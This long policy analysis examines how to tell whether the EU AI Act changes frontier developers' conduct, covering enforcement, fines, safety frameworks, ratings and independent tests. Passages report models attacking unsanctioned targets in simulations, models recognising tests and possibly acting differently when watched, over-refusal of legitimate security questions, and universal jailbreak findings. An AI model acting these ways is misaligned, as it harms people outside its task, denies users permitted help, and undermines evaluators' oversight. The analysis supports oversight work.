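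The Commission can still request any information it needs to judge whether a provider complies with the Act. This can include information about containment in a laboratory, because weak containment there may indicate weak security around released models. The dispute matters more for orders and fines, and only the Court of Justice can settle it. If the companies won, some of the most dangerous events in AI development would be missing from the Act's enforcement record, however well the AI Office did its job.

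### How long cases took under the Digital Services Act

The Commission's first cases under the Digital Services Act give some idea of how long the next steps could take and what they might achieve. Each began with an information request.

| Company | First request | Proceedings opened | Decision | Time from request to decision | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok (rewards programme) | April 2024 | April 2024 | Binding commitments, August 2024 | Under 4 months | TikTok withdrew the programme from the EU |
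| AliExpress | November 2023 | March 2024 | Binding commitments, June 2025 | About 19 months | AliExpress promised better detection of illegal products and better tracing of traders |
| X | October 2023 | December 2023 | Fine of €120 million, December 2025 | About 26 months | The Commission still objected to practices it had criticised in July 2024 |

The Commission fined X over its blue check marks, its records of advertisements and researchers' access to its data. The fine was the most forceful of the Commission's three steps, but TikTok changed its product fastest, giving up its programme without paying a fine. That programme was new and easy to give up, whereas an AI developer would find it much harder to give up its main model.

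Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission requesting information and publishing preliminary findings. This is plausible, but Christoph offers no before-and-after measure of the platforms' conduct.

So far, the AI Office is moving about as fast as the Commission did with large platforms. The Commission opened its case against X almost four months after those platforms' main duties began, and it was reportedly preparing its first AI cases four months after its powers over model providers began. If the OpenAI and Anthropic cases took as long as TikTok's, counting from October 2026, the Commission could have binding commitments by the end of January 2027. At the pace of the X case, a fine would come in December 2028, four months after the Commission's first evaluation of the AI Office is due. The evaluators might therefore have to judge the Office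 before it had finished a contested case.

### Why few orders can mean success or failure

Until decisions arrive, the number of orders will stay low. Whether that is good news depends on how closely the Office is looking.

| | Many orders | Few orders |
|---|---|---|
| **High scrutiny** | Correction: officials find real weaknesses that providers had left in place | Deterrence: providers fix weaknesses before officials find them |
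| **Low scrutiny** | Paperwork: officials pursue easy breaches, such as missing documents | Inactivity: nobody finds the weaknesses |

The number of orders does not show how closely the Commission examines the risks of frontier models. Ten orders could have made ten dangerous models safer, or they could all have concerned late summaries of training data. If there are no orders, providers might be preparing for tough questions or might have learned not to expect any. Even when scrutiny is high, a low count could mean that the Commission is avoiding disputes over the weaknesses its officials find.

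An observer needs a separate measure of scrutiny to tell deterrence from inactivity. Useful measures would include the share of answers that led to further questions, the number of evaluations, and the depth of access the Office demanded. If developers improved containment and evaluator access soon after the August requests but made no similar progress on subjects the Commission hadn't raised, that would suggest the questions had an effect. Comparing companies that received the security questions with those that didn't would be less reliable, because the Commission left out developers it was already talking to.

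The trend in the number of orders could also mislead. A capable regulator may issue many orders in its first years, while it works through old problems, and fewer later as companies learn what it expects. The number would also fall if the regulator lost interest or political support.

The record suggests that officials are scrutinising OpenAI and Anthropic. They rejected the companies' voluntary documents as insufficient and kept asking questions. However, there is no public sign that officials have used Article 92 to test a model, and much less is known about how closely they are looking at other providers.

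### Whether the threat of a fine is large enough

Deterrence also depends on what a company stands to lose. For example, a provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of 3% of that, or €600 million. Suppose it has found a weakness in a new model and thinks that releasing the model anyway carries a 5% chance of that fine.

expected fine = 0.05 × €600 million = €30 million

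Suppose the new model would bring in €2 billion a year, and the company never recovers revenue it loses through a delay. The table compares three ways to remove the risk of a fine.

| Response | Cost | Chance of the maximum fine at which it pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Add a safeguard | €10 million | 1.7% |
| Delay the release by a week | €38 million | 6.4% |
| Delay the release by a month | €167 million | 28% |

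At a 5% chance of a fine, a company that cared only about money would pay for the safeguard but would not delay for even a week. The threat of a fine is much better at producing cheap fixes than long delays. If only half of the lost revenue would have been profit, a week's delay would cost €19 million and be worthwhile, but a month's delay would still not be worthwhile.

These figures probably overstate the incentive the fine creates. Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate, so the maximum should be rare. With a fine of €60 million instead, a 5% chance would mean an expected loss of only €3 million, too little to justify the safeguard. The safeguard may also reduce the chance of a fine without eliminating it. If it cut the chance of the maximum fine from 5% to 3%, the expected saving would be €12 million, barely more than the safeguard's cost.

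Closer scrutiny can make fines a stronger deterrent even if the maximum fine stays the same. The 5% chance of a fine might combine a 25% chance that the Office discovers the weakness with a 20% chance that the Commission then imposes the fine. If the Office doubled its chance of discovery to 50%, the expected fine would rise to €60 million and a week's delay would become worthwhile.

The power to restrict a model may deter providers more than the fine does. If the same provider earned 20% of its turnover in the EU, losing that market for six months would cost it €2 billion. Even a 2% chance of this would mean an expected loss of €40 million, more than the expected fine. But providers know that the Commission would hesitate to restrict a widely used model, because this would also hurt European businesses that rely on it.

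The calculation leaves out a company's other reasons for caution, any of which could matter more than the fine. A decision to delay a model would therefore be weak evidence that the threat of a fine had worked.

### What an order that reduces risk would contain

A corrective order is good evidence of lower risk only if it changes the model or how people can use it, and somebody checks the result. The order should name the hazard, require a particular safeguard, set a deadline and provide for a new test. For example, the hazard might be that an AI agent already on the market sometimes breaks into outside systems while doing ordinary work for a customer, as found by evaluators.

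| Part of the order | Order that improves paperwork | Order that reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The Model Report is incomplete | The agent breaks into systems that the customer did not ask it to touch |
| Safeguard | Describe existing controls in more detail | Block connections to any system the customer has not approved |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 30 days, with the agent's internet access switched off until then |
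| New test | The provider confirms that it has complied | Independent experts try 200 times to make the agent break in |

More failed attempts give stronger evidence that the agent rarely breaks in. If the experts fail in all 200 attempts, they can be 95% confident that the agent breaks in on fewer than about 1.5% of such attempts. If they make only 20 attempts and all fail, they can say with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 14%. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent and resemble real use. A determined attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the experts.

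Article 93 requires neither a deadline nor a new test, so both depend on how the Commission words the order. Binding commitments could contain the same four parts and might arrive sooner, since the provider would not be contesting them. Vague commitments would be worse than none, because the Commission would have declared that it had no further grounds for action. It can reopen proceedings if commitments are broken, measures prove ineffective or the systemic risk changes significantly, but without a new test it might not find out that any of these has happened.

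Outsiders would also need to see enough of the order to judge it. Articles 91 to 93 don't require the Commission to publish its requests or measures. Once the provider had fixed the weakness, the Commission could still publish the type of hazard, the kind of safeguard, the deadline and whether the model passed the new test.

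## Changes in how developers test, secure and release models

A corrective order would leave a dated record of why a developer changed a model. Most changes will come without an order, so observers have to identify what developers changed and then judge whether the Act contributed. The leading developers have extensively rewritten their safety documents since the Code appeared in July 2025, but there is much less evidence that the Act has changed how they test, secure or release models.

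### Five practices to watch

The table lists practices that would reduce danger if developers improved them. The last column draws mainly on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates nine companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026, including their survey answers.

| Practice | Change that would lower risk | Where outsiders can see it | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
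| Outside testing before release | Independent experts finish their tests before launch and can publish the results | System cards, testers' own reports | Common among the leaders, but some developers pay their testers |
| Risk thresholds that bind | A set test result triggers a particular safeguard or stops the release | Safety frameworks, read beside later release decisions | Mostly described in words; OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers |
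| Protection of model weights | More capable thieves would fail | Stated security targets, outside audits, reported thefts | Companies disclose too little to grade |
| Safeguards on models used inside the company | Checks come before staff use the model widely | Risk reports, system cards, whistleblowers | Few companies disclose when the checks take place |
| Releases delayed or limited for safety | People likely to misuse the model get it later or not at all | Company announcements, lists of approved users | Visible only when the company announces it |

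Weight protection is the hardest of these to judge from outside. Companies usually publish only a security target, often on RAND's five-level scale. Level 4 would protect a model from theft by states. Level 5 would stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, but RAND considers that level impossible to reach at present. Google DeepMind recommends Level 3 or 4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research, but only Level 2 or above for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A company can raise its target without improving its security, so an outside audit of its defences would be much better evidence.

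Being open about internal use can make a company look worse. OpenAI is the only company that told the Future of Life Institute how its outside testing relates to internal use. It said that outside testers finished only after a period of broad use by staff. Other companies may do the same or worse.

### What the safety frameworks gained and lost

The table compares the public frameworks of five developers across the period when the Code appeared. A sixth developer, Mistral, has published none.

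| Company | Versions | Added | Weakened or removed | Link to the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025), joined by a Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Harmful manipulation; a lower bar for severe harm | Persuasion as a risk category and a limit on risky releases, both before the Code | OpenAI names the Code and California's law as reasons |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) to 3.4 (July 2026), joined by a Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | Risk Reports, public safety goals, sabotage by AI | Pledge to pause; promise of security against states | The compliance framework answers the Code; Anthropic gives other reasons for rewriting its policy |
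| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 (February 2025) to 3.1 (April 2026) | Manipulation, fuller coverage of misalignment and internal use | Pause commitments | Timing only |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025), then Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | Loss of control, more detailed threat models | Pause commitments | Timing only; Meta refused to sign |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | No newer version by June 2026 | None recorded | Published within weeks of its promise to sign the safety chapter |
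| Mistral | No public framework | | | Signed the whole Code |

"Timing only" means that the Future of Life Institute links the updates to approaching American and European deadlines, not that the company cited the Code as its reason. Mistral may have sent the AI Office a framework privately, since the Code does not always require signatories to publish even a summary.

Anthropic made the most striking retreat. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company dropped that language on 24 February 2026, seven months after the Code appeared. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic also turned Level 4 security from its own commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry. In the company's favour, they add that the old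 policy already had a footnote letting it lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them, and that the new policy did not lower any safeguard then in place.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It mentioned the EU's Code only as one of several rules that its separate compliance framework addresses. Its explanation gives no reason to think that European law caused the change or did much to discourage it.

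The same rewrite added useful Risk Reports, which Anthropic now publishes every three to six months. They cover its released models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk, and explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead with them. Williams and Freund find the contents broadly consistent with what California and the Code expect companies to report. Having to write such an analysis for regulators may have made it easier to publish one, although Anthropic presents the reports as its own idea.

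OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a compliance document alongside their voluntary policy, and the two treat competitors differently. Under OpenAI's voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, the company can relax its requirements if a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must acknowledge this publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise. OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has no such exception, and the company does not deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk until it has sufficiently reduced that risk. Anthropic's voluntary policy also allows it to weigh what competitors do, while its compliance framework judges remaining risk by the scale and probability of harm.

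The difference will matter when a rival releases a dangerous model first. If OpenAI then relaxed its safeguards everywhere, its compliance document would have had no effect, whereas holding back its own model and citing the document would be good evidence that a legal text had changed a release.

### What the company ratings measure

For the AI Safety Index, seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The Future of Life Institute gave the experts evidence on 37 indicators, did not fix the indicators' weights, and averaged the experts' grades. Only five of the companies answered the institute's survey.

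| Company | Position on the Code | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade and score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Signed | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Signed, as Google | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Refused | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | D | F (0.47) |
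| Mistral | Signed | Not rated | F (0.33) |

The four companies that signed the whole Code average 1.82, against 0.89 for Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. This is poor evidence that signing made any company safer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published safety frameworks long before the Code existed, and Mistral came last despite signing all of it. One of the 37 indicators also gives credit for signing, which accounts for a small part of the gap.

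The changes over time do not favour the Code either. Among companies that had signed at least its safety chapter, none improved between the two editions and two got worse, while Meta, which refused to sign, was the only company to improve. But both editions came out after the Code, so comparing them cannot show how grades changed from before the Code to after it. The later edition also added indicators on major incidents and on military use, which the Code does not regulate. The grades for safety frameworks alone are more relevant, and their range reflects how much each company has written down and how firmly it has committed itself. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

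The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, and Stuart Russell, one of the seven graders, joined the November letter calling for stronger enforcement of the Act. The bigger limitation, which the institute acknowledges, is that it has to take companies' own statements as true.

The other main rating measures disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40, well below that of the previous edition, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). The average fell partly because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. xAI scored 14 and shared nothing about the risks of its models or its steps to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute.

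The index appeared four months after the Act's duties for model providers began, but it graded older models, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. These three were on the market before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to make them comply. The scores are therefore more useful as a baseline than as a measure of the Act's effect. If average scores rose in later editions, and fastest for the items that the Act requires companies to publish, the Act would be a plausible cause. Even then, the improvement would be in disclosure, and a company can gain points by disclosing information, such as energy use, that doesn't show whether its model can help build a weapon.

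### Testing whether the Act caused a change

The best way to test whether the Code changed developers' practices is to look at a risk that the Code covers and other possible causes of change do not. Harmful manipulation is one such risk, because it is on the Code's list but outside the definition of catastrophic risk in California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it would instead address the risk through its terms of service and by monitoring use of its models after release. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes and disputes the company's explanation that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. Thirteen months later, almost certainly because of the Code, OpenAI covered manipulation again, but only in the Frontier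 Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators.

OpenAI's approach to manipulation seems hardly to have changed. In the new document, OpenAI argues that measures such as monitoring after release may work better than tests before release, which is close to what it had announced before the Code existed. It calls its approach exploratory and publishes no risk tiers for manipulation, although the Code requires measurable ones. The full framework that goes to the AI Office may contain them. If a later public version introduced tiers, with a test that could delay a release, the Code would have changed how OpenAI handles manipulation as well as the headings in its document.

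The other companies fit this pattern only partly. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. The March 2026 version also had two tiers for manipulation, which Anthropic likewise treats as exploratory. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold is also exploratory. Meta's 2026 framework has no section on manipulation, which is consistent with its refusal to sign. xAI signed the safety chapter, but its numerical thresholds cover only biological and chemical risks and loss of control.

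Developers' rules for models used inside the company are more likely a response to California's law than to the EU AI Act, because California's law explicitly covers extensive internal use, while how far the Act covers it is disputed. Some of these rules predate both laws. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had already included the risk of misaligned models in internal use.

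Shared wording can show which law a company drew on. OpenAI's document covers weight protection under four headings, which match the subjects and order of the Code's security appendix: unreleased model weights, interface access to them, insider threats and security assurance. But OpenAI uses California's definition of a severe incident, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its voluntary framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's compliance framework combines the two sources in one sentence, which describes large-scale harm from the most advanced models in the Commission's terms and then adds the Californian figures.

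A match in wording is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Williams and Freund point out, the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for the laws. Companies may also copy from one another or from a template, such as the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew mainly from the Code and released for anyone to use. An observer therefore needs to know what companies were doing before the Code appeared in July 2025. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a starting point, since it matched existing practices to the Code's safety and security measures that same month.

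Even new wording may describe existing conduct. OpenAI says its governance framework is meant to explain how it meets its legal obligations and to document its current processes. Readers can infer from the headings, which match the Code's, who the document is for, but not whether OpenAI changed its practices, for example by encrypting a file it had previously left unencrypted.

A practice that a company adopts only for the EU is easy to attribute to EU law. Christoph describes compliance teams as choosing between a package for Europe alone and one that other regulators could also accept. OpenAI mostly chose the shared package, with a few parts specific to the EU. It promises updated Model Reports only for models subject to the Act, and has the board of its Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. These procedures are probably effects of European law. A company would probably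 introduce a stronger safeguard everywhere, though, so the Act's most valuable effects may be the hardest to trace to it.

**Earlier promises and commercial pressure.** All six companies in the framework table had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. They had already agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below them. The existence of a framework therefore can't be credited to the Act. Commercial pressure can help or hinder safety, since business customers want secure products but competitors' launches push companies to release quickly. An improvement made despite strong pressure to hurry is better evidence that regulation had an effect than one customers were already asking for.

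### Two safety measures with no evident EU cause

Two of the clearest safety measures of 2026 have no obvious connection with the Act. They suggest how much developers would do without it. Anyone who counts limited releases as a success of EU oversight would have to subtract those that developers would have chosen anyway.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run, and found thousands of them across nearly every major operating system and browser. According to Anthropic (2026), the company gave the model to the launch partners of its Project Glasswing programme and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. This reduces the danger,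 at least while the restriction lasts, because most would-be attackers do not have the model.

Several facts make it less likely that EU oversight caused the limited release of Mythos. The Commission did not yet have enforcement powers. A company that limited a release to satisfy the AI Office would presumably also have shown the Office the model, but EU bodies negotiated for months for access to Mythos. Pressure could also have come from the US government. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public in June, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds.

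The case also shows that a framework can be a poor guide to what a developer will do. Anthropic removed references to cyber operations from its voluntary policy in February, two months before it restricted a model because of the risk of such operations. But its compliance framework did have tiers for cyberattacks, and the Act's duties had applied since August 2025, so the law may have played some part. A risk assessment from before April that applied those tiers to Mythos and therefore recommended a limited release would greatly strengthen the case that the Act influenced the decision.

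The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above the previous model's 33%.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the material | 90.5 − 81 | 9.5 points lower |
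| Change from the previous model | 81 − 33 | 48 points higher |
| Share of the gain that the removal took back | 9.5 ÷ (90.5 − 33) | about 17% |

Moonshot's safeguard doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Checking only whether Moonshot had added a safeguard would show an improvement, while comparing the new model with the old one would show a large increase in danger. Both results would be correct, so an indicator has to state which comparison it makes.

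Removing the material is harder to undo than adding a filter. The model's weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone who runs a downloaded model can switch off a filter, but restoring missing knowledge takes work. A determined attacker could still train the model on the missing material. Moonshot's stated aim of limiting misuse would have been as good a reason to remove it without the Act, and there is no public evidence that the EU influenced the decision.

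### Whether the law prevents retreat

Supporters of the Act can accept all of this and still argue that its main value is in stopping companies from weakening their practices. A legal minimum would have no visible effect as long as companies did more than it required. Anthropic made this argument about California's law in December 2025, writing that legal duties ensure companies can't quietly abandon their commitments as models improve or competition grows. Two months later, it openly dropped its pledge to pause.

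Oversight would need to stop developers from retreating from their voluntary safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to suggest that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

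The Code provides part of a floor. It allows signatories to proceed only if a model's systemic risks are acceptable, which is close to the promise that Anthropic withdrew, but each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. Signatories must also name the kinds of thieves they intend to keep out, but the Code does not require Level 4 security, so Anthropic could drop its promise of Level 4 and still comply. A company that already does more than the Code requires can cut back a good deal before breaching it.

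To test whether the Code keeps companies from weakening their safety practices, observers could compare practices that the Code covers with practices that no law covers. Suppose that over two years signatories weakened four of ten uncovered practices and only one of ten covered ones. That would suggest the Code was preserving some practices, unless its drafters had mainly chosen ones that companies were happy to keep. The evidence would be stronger if Meta, which has not signed the Code but faces the same commercial pressure, had weakened both kinds equally. Because Meta is still bound by the Act, this comparison would measure what the Code adds but miss part of the Act's effect.

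Individual cases could be more persuasive evidence that the Code constrains developers. A whistleblower or an internal document might show that executives wanted to skip a round of testing before a launch and that the company's lawyers stopped them because of the Code. A company might also drop a safeguard in countries without such rules but keep it in Europe. A signatory loosening its definition of acceptable risk shortly before a difficult launch would suggest the opposite. If the AI Office didn't object, the company would have weakened its safety standard without breaking a rule.

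## Independent tests of models and their safeguards

Outside tests measure a model's danger more directly than any document, because a provider can rewrite its framework but not the results of someone else's test. They are especially useful when testers repeat them on each new release. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran it through simulated cybersecurity exercises to see whether it would attack targets it had no permission to touch. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that the model attacked such targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's frameworks could not have revealed this, and a test of one model would not have shown whether the behaviour was becoming more common across the company's models.

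### How safeguards can improve while danger grows

The earlier formula for successful attacks on a hypothetical model can be written more generally:

remaining risk = capability × exposure × share of attempts that get past the safeguards

For deliberate misuse, capability is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's full help, and exposure is the number of attempts. The figures in the table are invented.

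| Model | Capability | Exposure | Share past the safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 2% | 1,000 | 50% | 10 |
| This year's model | 10% | 2,000 | 20% | 40 |
| This year's model with last year's safeguards | 10% | 2,000 | 50% | 100 |
| This year's model with safeguards that keep risk level | 10% | 2,000 | 5% | 10 |

The new safeguards stop 80% of attempts, up from 50%, yet successful attacks rise from 10 to 40. The third row shows the counterfactual, in which safeguards still stop only 50% of attempts. If the Act had caused the whole improvement in safeguards, it would have prevented 60 successful attacks, even though the total rose.

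The relation is rough because it treats all attacks as equally harmful. It also needs adapting for loss of control, where there may be no attacker. Exposure might then be the hours AI agents work without supervision, and the safeguards would be monitoring and containment.

Capability is clearly rising. In December 2025, the best models still had low success rates on the second and third of nine stages in one of AISI's practice networks. A year later, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest practice network so far, which had no deliberately built-in weaknesses. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures capability, not what an ordinary customer could do.

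More capable models don't automatically come with better safeguards. When AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attack, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. The strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the developer put into them, which a regulator could influence.

### How hard the safeguards are to break

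The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the strength of a model's safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the model to answer a wide range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

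Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against most heavily. Progress was much slower for other kinds of misuse, for some developers and for models whose weights anyone can download. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Both models came out before the Commission had enforcement powers, so the 40-fold gain also suggests how much the best developers will do without enforcement.

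The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that AISI's testers had got hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The model and the type of misuse were different from those in the seven-hour result, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards had weakened. It may even be progress, as AISI had often found requests outside biology much easier to unlock. Attackers' methods also improve. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a model that took seven hours to break in 2025 might take less time now.

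FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, compared models from four developers under identical conditions. It automatically combined known attack techniques, sent the models several hundred thousand prompts, and estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would need to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and at less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

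All four developers have signed the Code's safety chapter, yet the cost of breaking their safeguards differed by a factor of more than 240, so the same commitments can evidently produce very different protection. FAR.AI's figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. A skilled attacker could find about ten times as many jailbreaks for some models. FAR.AI published the results on 29 July 2026, four days before the Commission's powers began, so they are a useful baseline.

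### The EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index

The Systemic Risk Index, which EuroSafeAI released in September 2026, scores models on the risks listed in the Code. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) grouped 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks and ran them on 18 models from nine providers.

Each model first gets an item as published. This result doesn't count towards the grade, because the model may have seen the item in training. The researchers then alter the item in four ways: they reword it, switch between formal and casual language, reframe the request, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, another AI model builds a realistic work setting around the request, with instructions, documents, earlier conversation and pressure to finish the task.

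Fixed rules score the answers to some benchmarks, and two AI models judge the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI made the two judges, and their models also took the top two places, which could suggest bias. On a small sample, the judges agreed with human graders almost as well as the humans agreed with each other.

For the grades below, each item's score is its lowest across the altered versions. The researchers average these scores within each of the four risks, then average the four results to get the overall score. Scores run from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, and are converted into 15 grades from F- to A+. Using the lowest scores reduces models' results by 14 to 37 points compared with a plain average.

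| Provider | Overall | Weapons (CBRN) | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Manipulation | Position on the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ (73.5) | 85.7 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 59.8 | Signed |
| OpenAI | B (67.5) | 82.4 | 67.9 | 64.4 | 55.4 | Signed |
| xAI | C+ (59.6) | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 | Safety chapter only |
| Z.ai | C+ (59.3) | 62.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 48.1 | Not known to have signed |
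| Google | C (50.9) | 60.9 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 37.4 | Signed |
| Alibaba | C (48.3) | 53.6 | 47.8 | 52.9 | 39.1 | Not signed |
| Meta | D+ (33.9) | 37.5 | 34.3 | 32.5 | 31.3 | Refused |
| DeepSeek | D (31.6) | 29.2 | 23.5 | 38.8 | 35.0 | Not signed |
| Mistral | F+ (17.9) | 9.4 | 10.2 | 25.2 | 26.7 | Signed |

The five providers that signed at least the Code's safety chapter average 53.9, and the other four average 43.3, but signing did not always go with a higher score. Mistral signed the whole Code and came last, as it did in the Future of Life Institute's company ratings, while Z.ai scored higher than Google without signing.

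Nine providers are too few to show whether that difference of 10.6 points is more than chance. Of the 126 ways to choose five providers out of nine, 25 (about 20%) would give the chosen five at least as large a lead. Without Mistral, the figure would be 2 out of 70, or about 3%. Whether the pattern looks like chance therefore depends on one company, and excluding Mistral after seeing its score would bias the result.

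Meta's grade is based on two Llama models that it released before the Act's duties began, and one is almost certainly too small to count as a systemic-risk model. The index also has no scores from before the Code, so it cannot show whether signing changed anything.

The weapons score combines two benchmarks on which Google's results differed widely: 97.2 on direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm, but 24.6 on requests for more specific technical help. The loss-of-control score comes from a single benchmark of forced-choice questions, for example about whether the model wants power or survival. The answers are weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent with access to a company's computers.

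The index and FAR.AI also differ on xAI, which has the second-highest cyber score in the index. FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5's safeguards took the least work to break for cyberattack requests. The results are compatible because the index mainly measures how a model responds to a harmful request. FAR.AI measured how much work it takes to find a request that the model won't refuse, which a determined attacker will do.

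A model can also score well by refusing too much. On a set of legitimate security questions that the index reports but doesn't grade, Mistral scored 98.8 and Anthropic 54.6. Anthropic's models were much safer than Mistral's on the graded cyber questions, but they also refused many more of the legitimate ones.

Users of the index can include capability with this formula, where w is a weight between 0 and 1:

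score = safety^(1 − w) × (100 − capability)^w

With w at 0.5, a model that scores 80 for safety would get an index score of 80 if its capability were 20, but about 57 if its capability were 60. Including capability brings the index closer to measuring remaining risk. But the capability figure measures general ability, not the ability to help with an attack, and the index still omits exposure. The grades in the table do not include capability.

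### Why a good result may not mean a safe model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote or advised on, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. It cites a study of models that developers had adjusted to sound warm. These models made errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals, but scored about the same on standard benchmarks. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and some of the problems it describes have since become easier to measure.

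A model trained on a benchmark may have learned the right answers without becoming safer in general. In the EuroSafeAI index, altering the items changed every model's average score by less than four points, so there is little sign that the models had memorised exact wording. They may still have learned to recognise that type of question. Scale Labs, which publishes AI leaderboards, keeps some of its prompts private to prevent models from being trained on them.

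**Models that recognise a test.** In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

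A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it thinks it is being watched, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation is real.

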